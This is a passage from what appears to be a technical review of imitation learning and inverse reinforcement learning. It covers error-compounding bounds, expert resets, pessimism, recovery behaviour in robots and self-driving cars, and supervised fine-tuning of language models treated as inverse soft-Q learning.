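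Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, raised this lower limit. They showed that with three or more states, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order T^{3/2}/N, so MIMIC-MD has the best possible dependence on the horizon. They also showed that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) extended the T^{3/2}/N rate from tables of states to experts and rewards that are linear in known features.

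The 2021 paper also bears on the case for inferring a goal, because it examines what a learner gains by assuming that the expert's policy is optimal for the true reward. This assumption does not improve the worst case if the learner doesn't know the transitions, but it can help a great deal if the learner does. In worlds with three states and a reward only at the last step, a method that uses the assumption has a loss of order 1/N, however long the episode. Without the assumption, no method can reliably reduce the loss to order √T/N. Knowing that the expert has a goal therefore helps most when the learner can work out the consequences of its actions.

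### Learning the map by acting

Outside a simulator, the learner usually has to estimate how actions change the state. Abbeel and Ng's 2005 method, which the helicopter team used, builds its first model from the teacher's data and tries only policies that the model predicts will perform well, so it never takes actions just to explore.

On the road, a model fitted to the expert's drives would correctly predict a reward of 100 for staying in the lane for 100 steps. The learner would have no reason to try anything else, so it would never damage the car by exploring. But it would also never learn how to get back from the verge, where a gust of wind could still push the car.

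Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that starts without knowing the reward or the dynamics. In each round, their algorithm, MB-AIL, picks a reward under which its earlier policies do badly compared with the expert. It keeps every model that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one. From these, it chooses the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted reward, then tries that policy in the real environment. This optimism makes the learner explore deliberately, for example by driving onto the verge when a plausible model predicts that doing so leads to high reward.

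If the total reward is at most 1 and the learner may lose at most ε, the numbers it needs are of order

demonstrations: σ_E² log|ℛ| / ε²
practice episodes: σ² d log|𝒫| / ε²

Here ℛ is the class of candidate rewards, 𝒫 is the class of candidate models, and d measures how hard 𝒫 is to explore. The variances σ_E² and σ² measure how much the total reward varies by chance under the expert's policy and during practice, respectively. The learner uses demonstrations to find the reward and practice to find the dynamics, and it needs less of both in a predictable world. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the amount of practice needed, but the bound shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, so it barely constrains how much practice is necessary for a learner that already has many demonstrations.

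Their survey of earlier results shows that reducing the number of demonstrations can require far more episodes of practice. For a finite table of states and a deterministic expert, a 2023 algorithm by Xu and colleagues needs about as few demonstrations as MIMIC-MD without knowing the transitions in advance. Consider a world with 100 states, four actions and 100 steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, cloning needs about 100,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the largest possible reward, while Xu and colleagues' algorithm needs about 10,000, plus 400 million episodes of practice. These are upper bounds, and a learner might need far less. That much practice could still be worthwhile in a fast simulator, but a real car could not drive 400 million times, and the count gives no extra weight to episodes that end in a ditch.

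A learner needs practice if its recordings show only features of the expert's states, because it has no actions to clone. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that such a learner must interact with the environment, even if it has unlimited recordings. The number of interactions it needs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε².

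### The search inside inverse reinforcement learning

These counts assume that a program with a model can find the best policy in it. Many practical methods build no model and look for a good policy by trial and error, starting a new search for every candidate reward. Swamy and colleagues prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, getting within half of the best possible value this way takes on the order of Aᵀ interactions, where A is the number of actions.

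*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a binary tree much like the one in that framework. The expert always turns left, and only the leftmost leaf has a true reward. A candidate reward may put 1 on that leaf and one other, and 0 everywhere else. The learner gets no signal until it happens to reach one of the two. A tree with 30 levels has 1,073,741,824 leaves, and each attempt tests one. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take 34 years. The next candidate reward may put its extra 1 on a different leaf, and the learner would have to search again.

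The exponential amount of work arises because standard IRL compares the recordings with the learner's behaviour to choose a reward, but doesn't use them when it searches for a policy.

### Starting from the expert's states

The remedy in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* is the expert reset, which starts the learner's practice from a state in the expert's demonstrations. In the tree, the learner can start one step from the end of the expert's path, where it has only two actions to try. Once it has settled that choice, it starts one level higher, and so on. It may never find the extra reward on the other leaf, but it only needs to do as well as the expert under each candidate reward, not as well as possible. An earlier draft of the paper missed this point and wrongly concluded that resets would not work with some IRL algorithms.

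Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the last.

1. Put the learner in a state that the expert reached at step t.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the episode ends.
3. After many such runs, choose the policy for step t that compares best with the expert's action under the least favourable candidate reward.

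Each step takes on the order of T³A² log(|Π||ℛ|/δ)/ε² interactions. With two actions, 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and a logarithm of 10, this is about 4 billion. That is a lot of practice, but the number is far smaller than the roughly 10³⁰ leaves of a binary tree with 100 levels.

Learning a thousand policies for a thousand-step task would be cumbersome, so the paper also proposes No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), which learns only one. It picks a time step at random, puts the learner in one of the expert's states from that step, tries a random action and lets the current policy finish the episode. It then improves the policy using the results of every round so far.

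Errors can compound with both algorithms. In CLIFF, for example, the learner that makes a permanent mistake at the first step in one episode out of ten loses about 10 steps out of 100 on average. With NRMM, only one practice run in 100 starts at the first step, and the other 99 start further along the expert's path, past the point where the learner makes the mistake. The average loss over all the practice runs is therefore only 0.1 steps, or ε = 0.001 when divided by the 100 steps. The real loss of about 10 steps is εT², as with cloning.

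Practice can still beat cloning where mistakes are avoidable. In another example from the paper, a learner moves along three rows, and at each step it can move up, move down or stay in its row. The top two rows earn a reward and the bottom row does not. The expert always stays in the middle row. The learner has already settled its policy for the later steps. At the second step it slips down a row with probability 0.1, and from the third step on it stays in its row. It now has to choose its first move.

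The cloned policy goes straight on, as the expert did. In one episode out of ten, the learner then slips into the bottom row and stays there for the other 99 steps, so it loses 9.9 steps on average. MMDP tries each first action and follows it with the learner's own later policies. Moving up turns out to be better, because a slip then only brings the learner back to the middle row, and the loss falls to zero. Asking the expert about the first step would not have revealed this, since the expert never slips and would answer "straight on". The result also depends on the candidate rewards being the same for the top two rows. The recordings show only the middle row, so they cannot rule out a reward that penalises the top one.

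To limit both drawbacks, FILTER mixes the two kinds of practice, starting from an expert's state with probability α and from the usual start otherwise.

| Method | Where practice starts | Interactions in the worst case | Order of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | The usual start | Exponential in T | εT |
| MMDP and NRMM | The expert's states | Polynomial in T per round | εT² |
| FILTER | A mixture of both | Depends on α | The smaller of the two |

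The ε in each row is the error on that method's own starting states, so a small value means different things in different rows. For FILTER, the theory does not show how small both errors will become. A learner can do well on the mixture overall but badly from one kind of start.

The evidence that it helps is therefore experimental. Swamy and colleagues gave each learner 25 demonstrations of simulated walking and maze tasks. Plain cloning matches the expert on the walking tasks with that many demonstrations, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, which never happened in the expert's recordings. FILTER did better than both standard IRL and cloning on four of the five tasks. For walking, an even mixture worked better than expert resets alone, perhaps because the robot also has to learn to accelerate before it can match the expert's gait.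 In the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, starting from the expert's states every time worked best.

### Staying near the expert without resets

A simulator can put a robot in any state, but nobody can start a real robot halfway through a backflip, so researchers have looked for other ways to use the recordings during the search.

Many reinforcement learning programs learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, add the expert's transitions to it so that the learner can learn from good states before reaching them. They also use the expert's recorded next action when estimating a state's value. On four simulated robots, the learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2 to 18 times as fast as with a standard method.

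Another experiment tested recovery directly in a seven-level tree. The learner had "shaky hands" and took a random action 20% of the time. In every state, one action led back up to the previous state. The expert went down the left side without a slip, so the demonstrations contained neither the wrong branches nor the way back. The cloned policy could not recover from its slips. The learner that practised with the expert's transitions in its buffer learned by trial to climb back to the expert's path, and it collected more reward.

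Wu and colleagues point out that the expert's data alone does not stop needless searching. In the binary tree, a learner may know that the left path is good and still have to try every other path to find out that those are bad. Their method, HyIRL, makes the learner pessimistic about actions that are missing from its data. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no lower than −1, it can assign an untried right turn the lowest possible value, −100, and the learner goes left without exploring. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has only fixed data and must avoid overestimating actions it cannot test. In HyIRL the learner still practises, and each round adds its own runs to the data, so observed results replace the pessimistic estimates in places it has visited.

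In a small simulated maze, Wu and colleagues reached 97% of the expert's performance with HyIRL. Cloning reached 74%, and a learner with the expert's data in its buffer but no pessimism reached 21%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they replaced 1% of the actions with random ones. HyIRL then reached 107% of the expert's performance, the learner without pessimism 100% and cloning 78%. So practice accounted for most of the gain over cloning on HalfCheetah, but in the maze, practice without pessimism did far worse than no practice. The choice of offline algorithm also mattered. On HalfCheetah without the random actions, two of the four they tried approached the expert's level more slowly than the learner without pessimism.

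### When the learner cannot do what the expert did

Resets and pessimism both keep the learner near the expert's states, which makes sense only if the learner can act as the expert does there. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases where it can't. A humanoid robot that starts halfway through a backflip may learn to land, but be unable to jump high enough to reach that point on its own. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole as a person would, but lack the sense of touch needed to push it in.

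The main obstacle is computation, not the number of demonstrations. If the learner knows the dynamics, the STILE procedure finds a policy whose loss is at most a constant multiple of the loss that the learner's limitations make unavoidable, plus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. But STILE compares every pair of policies, and a class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs. Without further assumptions, no practical method can guarantee success, even if it can query the expert.

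Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, adds a condition on the policy class. Imagine improving the current policy at the expert's states, first with a free choice of actions and then with only the policies the learner can carry out. The completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest difference between the two improvements, over all current policies and candidate rewards. After n rounds, with unlimited expert data, the imitation gap is at most

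Tε_Π + T²ε + T√( log|ℛ| / n )

where ε is the error that remains in the policy search. More practice reduces the last two terms but not the first. At T = 100 and ε_Π = 0.05, the learner may lose 5 steps of reward however long it practises.

Starting states matter too. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that practice should start from states that the best policy the learner can achieve would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but weaker demonstrations by a robot built like the learner may cover those states better than perfect demonstrations by a person.

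One test used a simulated maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route and the learner had to find another way round. Of the methods that practised, only GUITAR solved it. FILTER, which started from the expert's states, failed. In other tests, the learner's limbs had different lengths from the expert's, so putting it in the expert's exact positions would have deformed its body. GUITAR learned faster than standard IRL in these tests, and cloning did poorly throughout.

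However, GUITAR's starting states in these experiments came from the best policy the learner could carry out, the policy a real learner would be trying to find. The results show that good starting states help, but provide less evidence about how to get them. GUITAR's bound also doesn't account for whether mistakes are reversible. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness error does not reflect the danger of being beside a cliff, where no policy can recover from a fall.

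## Evidence from robots and cars: where recovery behaviour comes from

People who record robot demonstrations seldom miss, so a robot arm that has just missed a mug is, much like a car on the verge, in a state that the demonstrations rarely cover. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, in which the operator returns the robot to an earlier stage of the task.

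Robots that learn from such recordings often carry on after a missed grasp and move an empty gripper to where the mug should go. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *FLARE* that this happens because the arm in a demonstration reaches the shelf only after it has picked up the mug, so a policy can learn to infer the stage of the task from the arm's position and ignore the mug.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from a more serious one. After a missed grasp, the mug is still where the task requires it and only the arm is in an unusual place, so the robot can try again. If the mug has toppled over, no action from the ordinary task helps until the mug is upright again. Unlike the ditch, this is a state the robot could recover from, but only with a skill that no ordinary demonstration contains.

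Researchers have tried to supply the missing recovery behaviour by altering the demonstrations, having people demonstrate recoveries, letting the robot practise with an inferred reward, and telling it whether its attempts succeeded.

### Altering the demonstrations

Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early version of this approach. DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead adds random noise to the expert's commands so that the recordings include corrections. Zhang and colleagues later recommended adding such noise for unstable systems. DART adjusts the noise to resemble the errors of the learner's own policy. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training collected 80% less than the expert. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better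 on average than cloning. The expert still has to make new recordings.

Driving researchers have created examples of recovery by altering existing recordings. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo found that plain cloning could not handle complex traffic even with 30 million examples. They shifted the car's position midway through some recorded stretches and fitted a smooth path back to the recorded one. Some of the altered drives ran into other cars or left the road, so the team added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, which gave the model information that the demonstrations did not contain.

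Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use nothing but existing demonstrations. Their method, PARS, applies to policies that predict a sequence of actions, here 20 steps or one second of motion. During training, a program adds a random error to the arm's sensed joint positions, speeds and gripper state, and leaves the rest of the observation alone. It then compares only the last ten predicted steps with the demonstration:

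loss = ℓ( f(o), a ) + λ · ℓ( f(õ)₁₁…₂₀, a₁₁…₂₀ )

Here o is the original observation, õ is the altered one, a is the demonstrated sequence, f is the policy's prediction, and λ is the weight of the second term.

Suppose a joint starts at 30 degrees in the demonstration and reaches 40 degrees halfway through the sequence. The program changes the sensed starting angle to 27 degrees. To match the second half of the demonstration, the policy now has to plan a movement of 13 degrees in the first half instead of 10, but it can spread the extra 3 degrees over that half in different ways. Ordinary noise augmentation also alters the sensed position, but it keeps the demonstrated sequence as the target from the first step, so the policy can't return gradually.

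PARS doesn't need practice because a low-level controller moves the joints to whatever positions the policy specifies. The engineers have built in the knowledge of what the arm's actions do, much as Pomerleau used geometry to calculate steering labels.

Park and Lee tested PARS on 51 simulated tasks from the RLBench collection, using a seven-jointed arm. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations by a planning program and then attempted its task 50 times. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

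| Type of policy | Cloning | Ordinary noise augmentation | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| Streaming flow | 49.8 | 46.7 | 61.6 |
| Transformer | 57.4 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| Action-chunking transformer | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 |
| Diffusion | 47.6 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| Diffusion, choosing among 32 plans | 53.5 | 56.7 | 60.2 |

All three methods used the same demonstrations and no practice, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain. The comparison with plain cloning still favours PARS somewhat, because Park and Lee report the best of several PARS settings for each task, while cloning had no such settings to tune. Noise augmentation is the fairer baseline because it also had settings to tune. Each policy came from a single training run.

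To check whether the policies planned a return, they also collected the states in which the cloned policies had strayed furthest from the demonstrations, then had each policy plan from there. With PARS, four of the six types planned a motion that ended closer to the demonstrated positions than it began. The two diffusion policies still moved away, though much less than before. But the program alters only the arm's state, not the objects, so PARS can teach an arm to rejoin its path but not to pick up a toppled mug. The tests also used exact measurements of the scene instead of camera images.

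FLARE uses a similar technique to break the link between the arm's position and the stage of the task. Between two stages of a demonstration, a program inserts a random arm movement and then a smooth return to the start of the next stage. The policy trains on the return and what follows, but not on the random movement. Its training data therefore shows the arm in many positions while the mug is still on the table, so the policy has to use the mug to determine what comes next.

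### People who show the way back

Recoveries that involve contact with objects are harder to synthesise, so in RaC, Hu and colleagues have people demonstrate them. An operator watches the robot and takes over with virtual-reality controllers when failure seems close. Operators also watch and intervene in Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, but they usually continue the task from wherever the robot has ended up. In RaC, the operator must first bring the robot back to a situation from an earlier part of the demonstrations, then complete the current stage. The episode ends there, because later stages would begin from states that the operator and the policy had reached together, which the policy alone might never reach. The robot then learns from the operator's actions by ordinary cloning.

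When a robot fails to get a hanger into a shirt collar, for example, the operator backs the hanger out and inserts it again. Demonstrating this is useful even though backing out undoes progress. Backing out is easy to learn because many earlier positions will do, whereas inserting the hanger takes precision. It also gives the robot another attempt. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the robot will succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

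The team tested RaC on a two-armed robot that had to hang up a child's shirt, seal an airtight container and pack a burger into a takeaway box. They ran 60 trials of each task, and 100 of a simulated assembly task. With five hours of training data, the robot hung up the shirt in 78.3% of trials. A team at Google had earlier reached 75% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took about 89 hours.

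That comparison gives only a rough estimate of the saving, because the two teams used different robots and networks, and with 60 trials the 95% confidence interval for RaC runs from about 66% to 87%. When Hu and colleagues matched the amount of human data on their own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as recording more full demonstrations, although they made this comparison on only one of the three real tasks. RaC also beat HG-DAgger throughout. The budgets were still not quite equal, because the robot's unaided successes were added to the training data without counting towards the human budget, an advantage that full demonstrations did not have.

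The comparison of RaC with HG-DAgger is more informative, since both methods use corrections from a person and neither infers a reward. They differed in the mix of behaviour in their data. In the simulated task, RaC produced one to two frames of correction for each frame of recovery, while operators who did not have to go back before correcting produced three to ten. Ending the episode after an intervention also worked better than letting it continue.

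Hu and colleagues report that success rises linearly with the number of recoveries a policy makes. They compare this to language models giving better answers when they reason for longer. But the policies that recovered most came from later rounds and had also learned from more data, so the trend does not show how much the recoveries contributed.

A trial ended as soon as the robot made a mistake it could not recover from, so RaC's results mainly concern missed insertions, scoops and grasps. FLARE handles changed scenes separately. The robot first attempts its tasks hundreds of times in simulation. A language model that can interpret video then reviews the failures, identifies which object needs resetting and finds when things went wrong. The simulator restores that moment, and a person gives 10 to 20 demonstrations of the repair, such as standing a cup upright. A program creates more examples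 by moving the whole arrangement of objects to new places, so that a jammed coffee pod, for instance, stays at the same angle in its holder.

Each repair becomes a separate skill with its own written instruction. A language model monitors the robot's work and switches to the repair skill when it detects that the scene has changed. The robot therefore needs this monitoring as well as the repair skill, and it has repair skills only for the kinds of accident that occurred in its earlier attempts.

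### Practising with an inferred reward

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, try to produce recovery behaviour without further human help. Their system, SAILOR, starts with an ordinary cloned policy, which proposes the next eight actions. A planner then looks for small changes to those actions that would lead to a better outcome.

For this it uses three more networks. A world model predicts the situation after each action. A reward model, which plays the part of GAIL's discriminator, scores each situation. A third network, V, estimates the rewards beyond the eighth step. If the cloned policy proposes the actions a and the planner considers a change Δ, the score is

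score(Δ) = r(z₀) + γ r(z₁) + … + γ⁷ r(z₇) + γ⁸ V(z₈)

where z₀ is the current situation and each later z is the world model's prediction for the actions a + Δ. The planner scores 256 possible changes, concentrates the next batch around the best ones, and repeats this six times. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the process starts again.

The world model can predict the results of the robot's mistakes because it learns from the robot's own attempts as well as from the demonstrations. The cloned policy makes the first fifth of these attempts, and the complete system makes the rest. The program periodically trains the cloned policy on the planner's choices, so the planner plays the role of the human expert in DAgger.

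Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks with camera images, such as opening a door and sorting a loaf and a can into bins. Depending on the task, the learner had between 1 and 100 demonstrations and between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice. SAILOR succeeded more often than the cloned policy on every task and with every number of demonstrations. On three tasks the team also trained the cloned policy on up to 200 demonstrations, and its success rate levelled off below SAILOR's.

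Both learners had equal demonstrations, but the cloned policy had no practice. The other learner's 500,000 steps, at 200 per attempt, amount to at least 2,500 attempts. A simulator puts the objects back after each attempt, but in a real kitchen a person would have to do it.

Another baseline did practise, using a reward model of the same kind to adjust the cloned policy directly by reinforcement learning, without a world model. Even with five times as much practice, it did not match SAILOR. The inferred reward is therefore not enough to explain the result, and much of the improvement comes from the world model and the planner. The reward was still essential, because nothing else in the system indicates which predicted outcome is better. The team removed other components one at a time and found that each one helped, but it did not try a different source of reward. The experiments therefore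 do not show how useful the inferred reward was compared with a true one.

To test recovery directly, the researchers let the cloned policy run until it failed, returned the simulation to a moment when failure was not yet certain, and let SAILOR continue from there. SAILOR completed the tasks in the examples shown, and its reward model distinguished successes from near misses, such as a tool passing just beside its hook. This is stronger evidence that SAILOR can avoid a failure in progress than that it can recover after failing.

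#### Choosing what to practise

A learner with a world model has to decide where to gather data. Many systems avoid situations that the model predicts poorly, because a planner could exploit the model's errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, point out that such a learner never collects the data that would improve the model in those places. Their system, RECON, therefore trains two policies with different rewards:

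main policy: D − 10U
explorer: D + 10U·G

D is the discriminator's score for resembling the expert. U measures the disagreement among ten versions of the world model, which is large in unfamiliar situations. G estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the main policy could recover from where the explorer ends up. The program calculates G by simulating five steps of the main policy inside the world model and checking whether D returns to its usual level. G differs from the recoverability u in DAgger's bound, which assumes that the expert takes over. The explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode. Only the main policy is used after training.

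On the road, the explorer would be drawn to the verge once the main policy could return from it, but not to the ditch. This is more selective than Li and colleagues' optimistic exploration method, which favours any place that might bring a high reward. However, G comes from the same world model that the explorer is supposed to improve. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can drive out of the ditch, the explorer has a reason to go there.

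The closest baseline, CMIL, uses the main policy's reward but lets that policy collect all the data. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for CMIL and then for RECON. For the tests in the last column, the researchers knocked the agent off course, weakened its actions or changed its weight and friction.

| Task | Normal conditions | Delayed actions | Knocks and changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
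| PointMaze | 41.3 / 100.0 | 30.3 / 100.0 | 16.0 / 47.0 |
| U-Maze | 40.0 / 45.0 | 36.7 / 44.2 | 32.5 / 38.3 |
| Closing a tap | 30.0 / 70.0 | 5.0 / 85.0 | 15.6 / 66.1 |
| Opening a drawer | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.0 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 92.6 |
| Pressing a handle | 75.0 / 70.0 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 77.8 / 86.1 |
| Hammering | 0.0 / 2.5 | 8.3 / 26.3 | 10.0 / 3.9 |

The gains are very large in PointMaze and on the tap task, and small, absent or negative elsewhere. The smaller differences are weak evidence because each method had only three training runs. CMIL even performed better on the hammering task with disturbances than without them.

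This experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the inferred reward from that of the data. Both learners inferred rewards in the same way from the same demonstrations and practised the same amount, so the improvement must come mainly from practising in more useful places. When Chen and colleagues kept the bonus for unfamiliar situations but removed G, performance fell later in training, most clearly in PointMaze and in a simulated walking task. In PointMaze, momentum carries the agent wide at a bend, and CMIL's agent spent much more time against the wall there. RECON had gathered more data just off the expert's path, where the agent needs to know how to correct its course.

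### Adding a task reward or a verdict on success

Other systems also give the learner feedback on whether it succeeded. The demonstrations don't contain this information, so results from these systems cannot show what a learner could work out from an expert's behaviour alone.

Many of these systems start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The company Physical Intelligence described one such system in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns from these labels to predict how well an attempt is going. Actions that did better than predicted are marked as good, and the policy is trained on both good and bad actions with their marks. When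 the robot runs, the policy is always given the "good" mark as an input, so that it produces actions like the good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed the task and roughly halved its failures.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to recovery. If a robot drops a towel and then picks it up again, cloning the whole episode teaches it to drop the towel too. The first stage of training therefore discards the part of each recording before the recovery begins.

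The second stage uses the full recordings, including failures, and attaches a number v to every step. Successful and corrective actions get 1, and actions that led to a mistake which the robot later repaired get 0. In an attempt that failed altogether, step t gets

v = V · (1 − t/T)³

where V measures how closely the attempt resembles successful ones. A step halfway through gets an eighth of V, so the policy can still learn from a good approach that ended in a bad grasp. The policy learns which actions go with which v, and in use it always receives v = 1.

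In simulation, the researchers held the gripper open for about a second just as the robot was about to grasp. Over ten tasks, the average success rate was 37.0% in standard scenes and 43.0% in randomly varied ones, compared with 15.0% and 15.4% for the same base model trained only on successful demonstrations. Those demonstrations included no recoveries, whereas the team's simulated dataset contains 6,392, so these figures do not separate the effect of the labels from that of the data.

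A towel-folding experiment with a real two-armed robot does this better. The table gives its success rates in per cent. The learner had 200 demonstrations and 50 recoveries (200 recoveries in the rows marked "large dataset"). In the disturbed trials, a person moved the towel, got in the way of the arm or made it lose its grip.

| Training data and labels | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40 | 20 |
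| With recoveries, mistakes cut off | 40 | 20 |
| Large dataset, no labels | 20 | 20 |
| Large dataset, labels from another method | 50 | 20 |
| Large dataset, RePO-VLA's labels | 70 | 70 |

The last three rows used the same large dataset, so more varied data did not help by itself, and the labels seem to have made the difference. However, each figure comes from only ten trials, so 70% against 20% means seven successes against two. In a separate check with 30 trials per setting, the same policy succeeded 22 times with v = 1 and 14 times with v = 0, a difference in the same direction.

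The labels also need enough data to work. With only 50 recoveries per task, the model averaged 30.0% over four disturbed tasks with the labels and 37.5% after the first stage alone, compared with 20.0% for the model that had seen only successes. Liufu and colleagues also reproduced the part of Physical Intelligence's method that learns from stored data. With 100 recoveries per task, the two methods performed about equally on the two tasks tested. Liufu and colleagues say their method is meant for recovering from the kinds of failure in its training data, not from failures in general.

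#### Driving with a penalty for crashing

Cars offer evidence on a larger scale. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities, and also let it practise in simulation. Leaving out some technical terms, the policy maximises

E[ total reward in practice ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) over the recordings ]

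The second term is the usual cloning objective, and the reward penalises collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone already did well in easy traffic, where the recordings had good coverage, but the combined method had 38% fewer failures in the most difficult situations. *RAD* (2025), by Hao Gao, Shaoyu Chen and colleagues, reports a similar pattern for a policy that drives from camera images. The policy trained in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, with imitation to keep its driving humanlike. Its collision rate was a third that of policies trained by imitation alone.

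In both studies, the combined method had practice and a hand-written reward that the cloned policy lacked, so the gain could have come from either. The penalty for crashing specifies how bad a crash is, which recordings of careful drivers don't show. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) trained a policy without any recordings. The policy practised for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself, and then outperformed earlier systems in recorded traffic scenes with human drivers.

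Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write down the exact weights of a driver's preferences. Lu, Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by writing a reward only for the few outcomes that everyone agrees are bad and learning the rest of the driving style from the recordings.

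## Evidence from language models: copying text and inferring a reward

Practice is easier to study with language models than with cars, because text needs no simulator. Each action adds a token to the text so far, so the learner knows exactly what every action will lead to. It can start practising from any partial answer, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. This is true only of models that just write text, because when a model operates a website, the result also depends on how the site responds.

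A language model trained on demonstrations may reach a state the expert never reached, where it has neither the expert's action nor the reward. Here, such a state is a partial answer that no demonstrator wrote. Suppose a model is calculating a week's wages and multiplies the overtime rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2. If every demonstration is a correct solution, none shows what to write after this mistake. The model can still correct it if it detects the mistake before giving its final answer.

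### Fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model further on prompts paired with expert responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that the expert is usually a person but can be a stronger model. The objective is the log loss of behaviour cloning, summed over the response's tokens.

In use, the model continues its own text instead of the expert's. Language researchers call this form of covariate shift exposure bias. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, cites the T²ε bound as a warning. It also points out that the loss gives a filler word the same weight as the action the website carries out.

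*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model should be able to produce "recovery tokens" that correct faulty reasoning. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes one way to teach this. The method keeps the model's own faulty partial answer as context but computes the loss only on a continuation that corrects it, so the model practises the correction without learning to repeat the mistake. The method still needs a person or a program to identify a correct continuation.

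### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

SFT seems to learn only which tokens to write. But Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it also solves a form of inverse reinforcement learning called inverse soft-Q learning. This method searches for a value function and derives both the policy and the reward from it. Give each possible next token a a value Q(s, a), and define

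V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

A language model already works this way, with Q as the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Inverse soft-Q learning chooses Q to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the expert's texts:

Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

The expression in brackets is the inferred reward for a token: the token's value minus the value of the text it leads to. If the finished text has a value of zero, regrouping the terms gives Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]. By the definition of π, this sum equals Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), so maximising it is the same as minimising the SFT loss. The proof assumes no discounting, deterministic transitions when a token is added, and no extra penalty on the reward.

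Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had studied a version with such a penalty. Their loss for each token is

−log π(a | s) + λ [ V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′) ]²

The squared term is the inferred reward, so λ controls how strongly the method discourages large rewards, and λ = 0 gives ordinary SFT. On school mathematics and news summaries, the penalty slightly improved performance and made outputs more varied. The model did not have to generate text during training, so inverse reinforcement learning can improve on SFT without that practice, but the improvement comes from the added preference for smaller rewards.

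The reward that Li and colleagues recover is less informative than it may sound. Without discounting, the definitions give

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping. Adding the same number to every raw score in a state changes V but not the probabilities, so SFT cannot determine these terms. The model's log-probability is one valid choice of reward, and anyone with the model can already compute it. It may be low for an error that no demonstrator made, because the network generalises from its training, but calling it a reward adds no evidence about that error.

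Practice on this reward need not change the model. If the learner also gets a bonus for varied output, with the weight the derivation assumes, it maximises the average of Σ(log π_SFT − log π). The maximum is zero, and the learner reaches it only by matching the fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, practice concentrates the learner's output on the texts to which the fine-tuned model already assigns the highest probability.

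Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most a constant multiple of the error in the policy. However, this result requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the equivalence with SFT leaves out.

### Practising on that reward

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total and practice favours short answers. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

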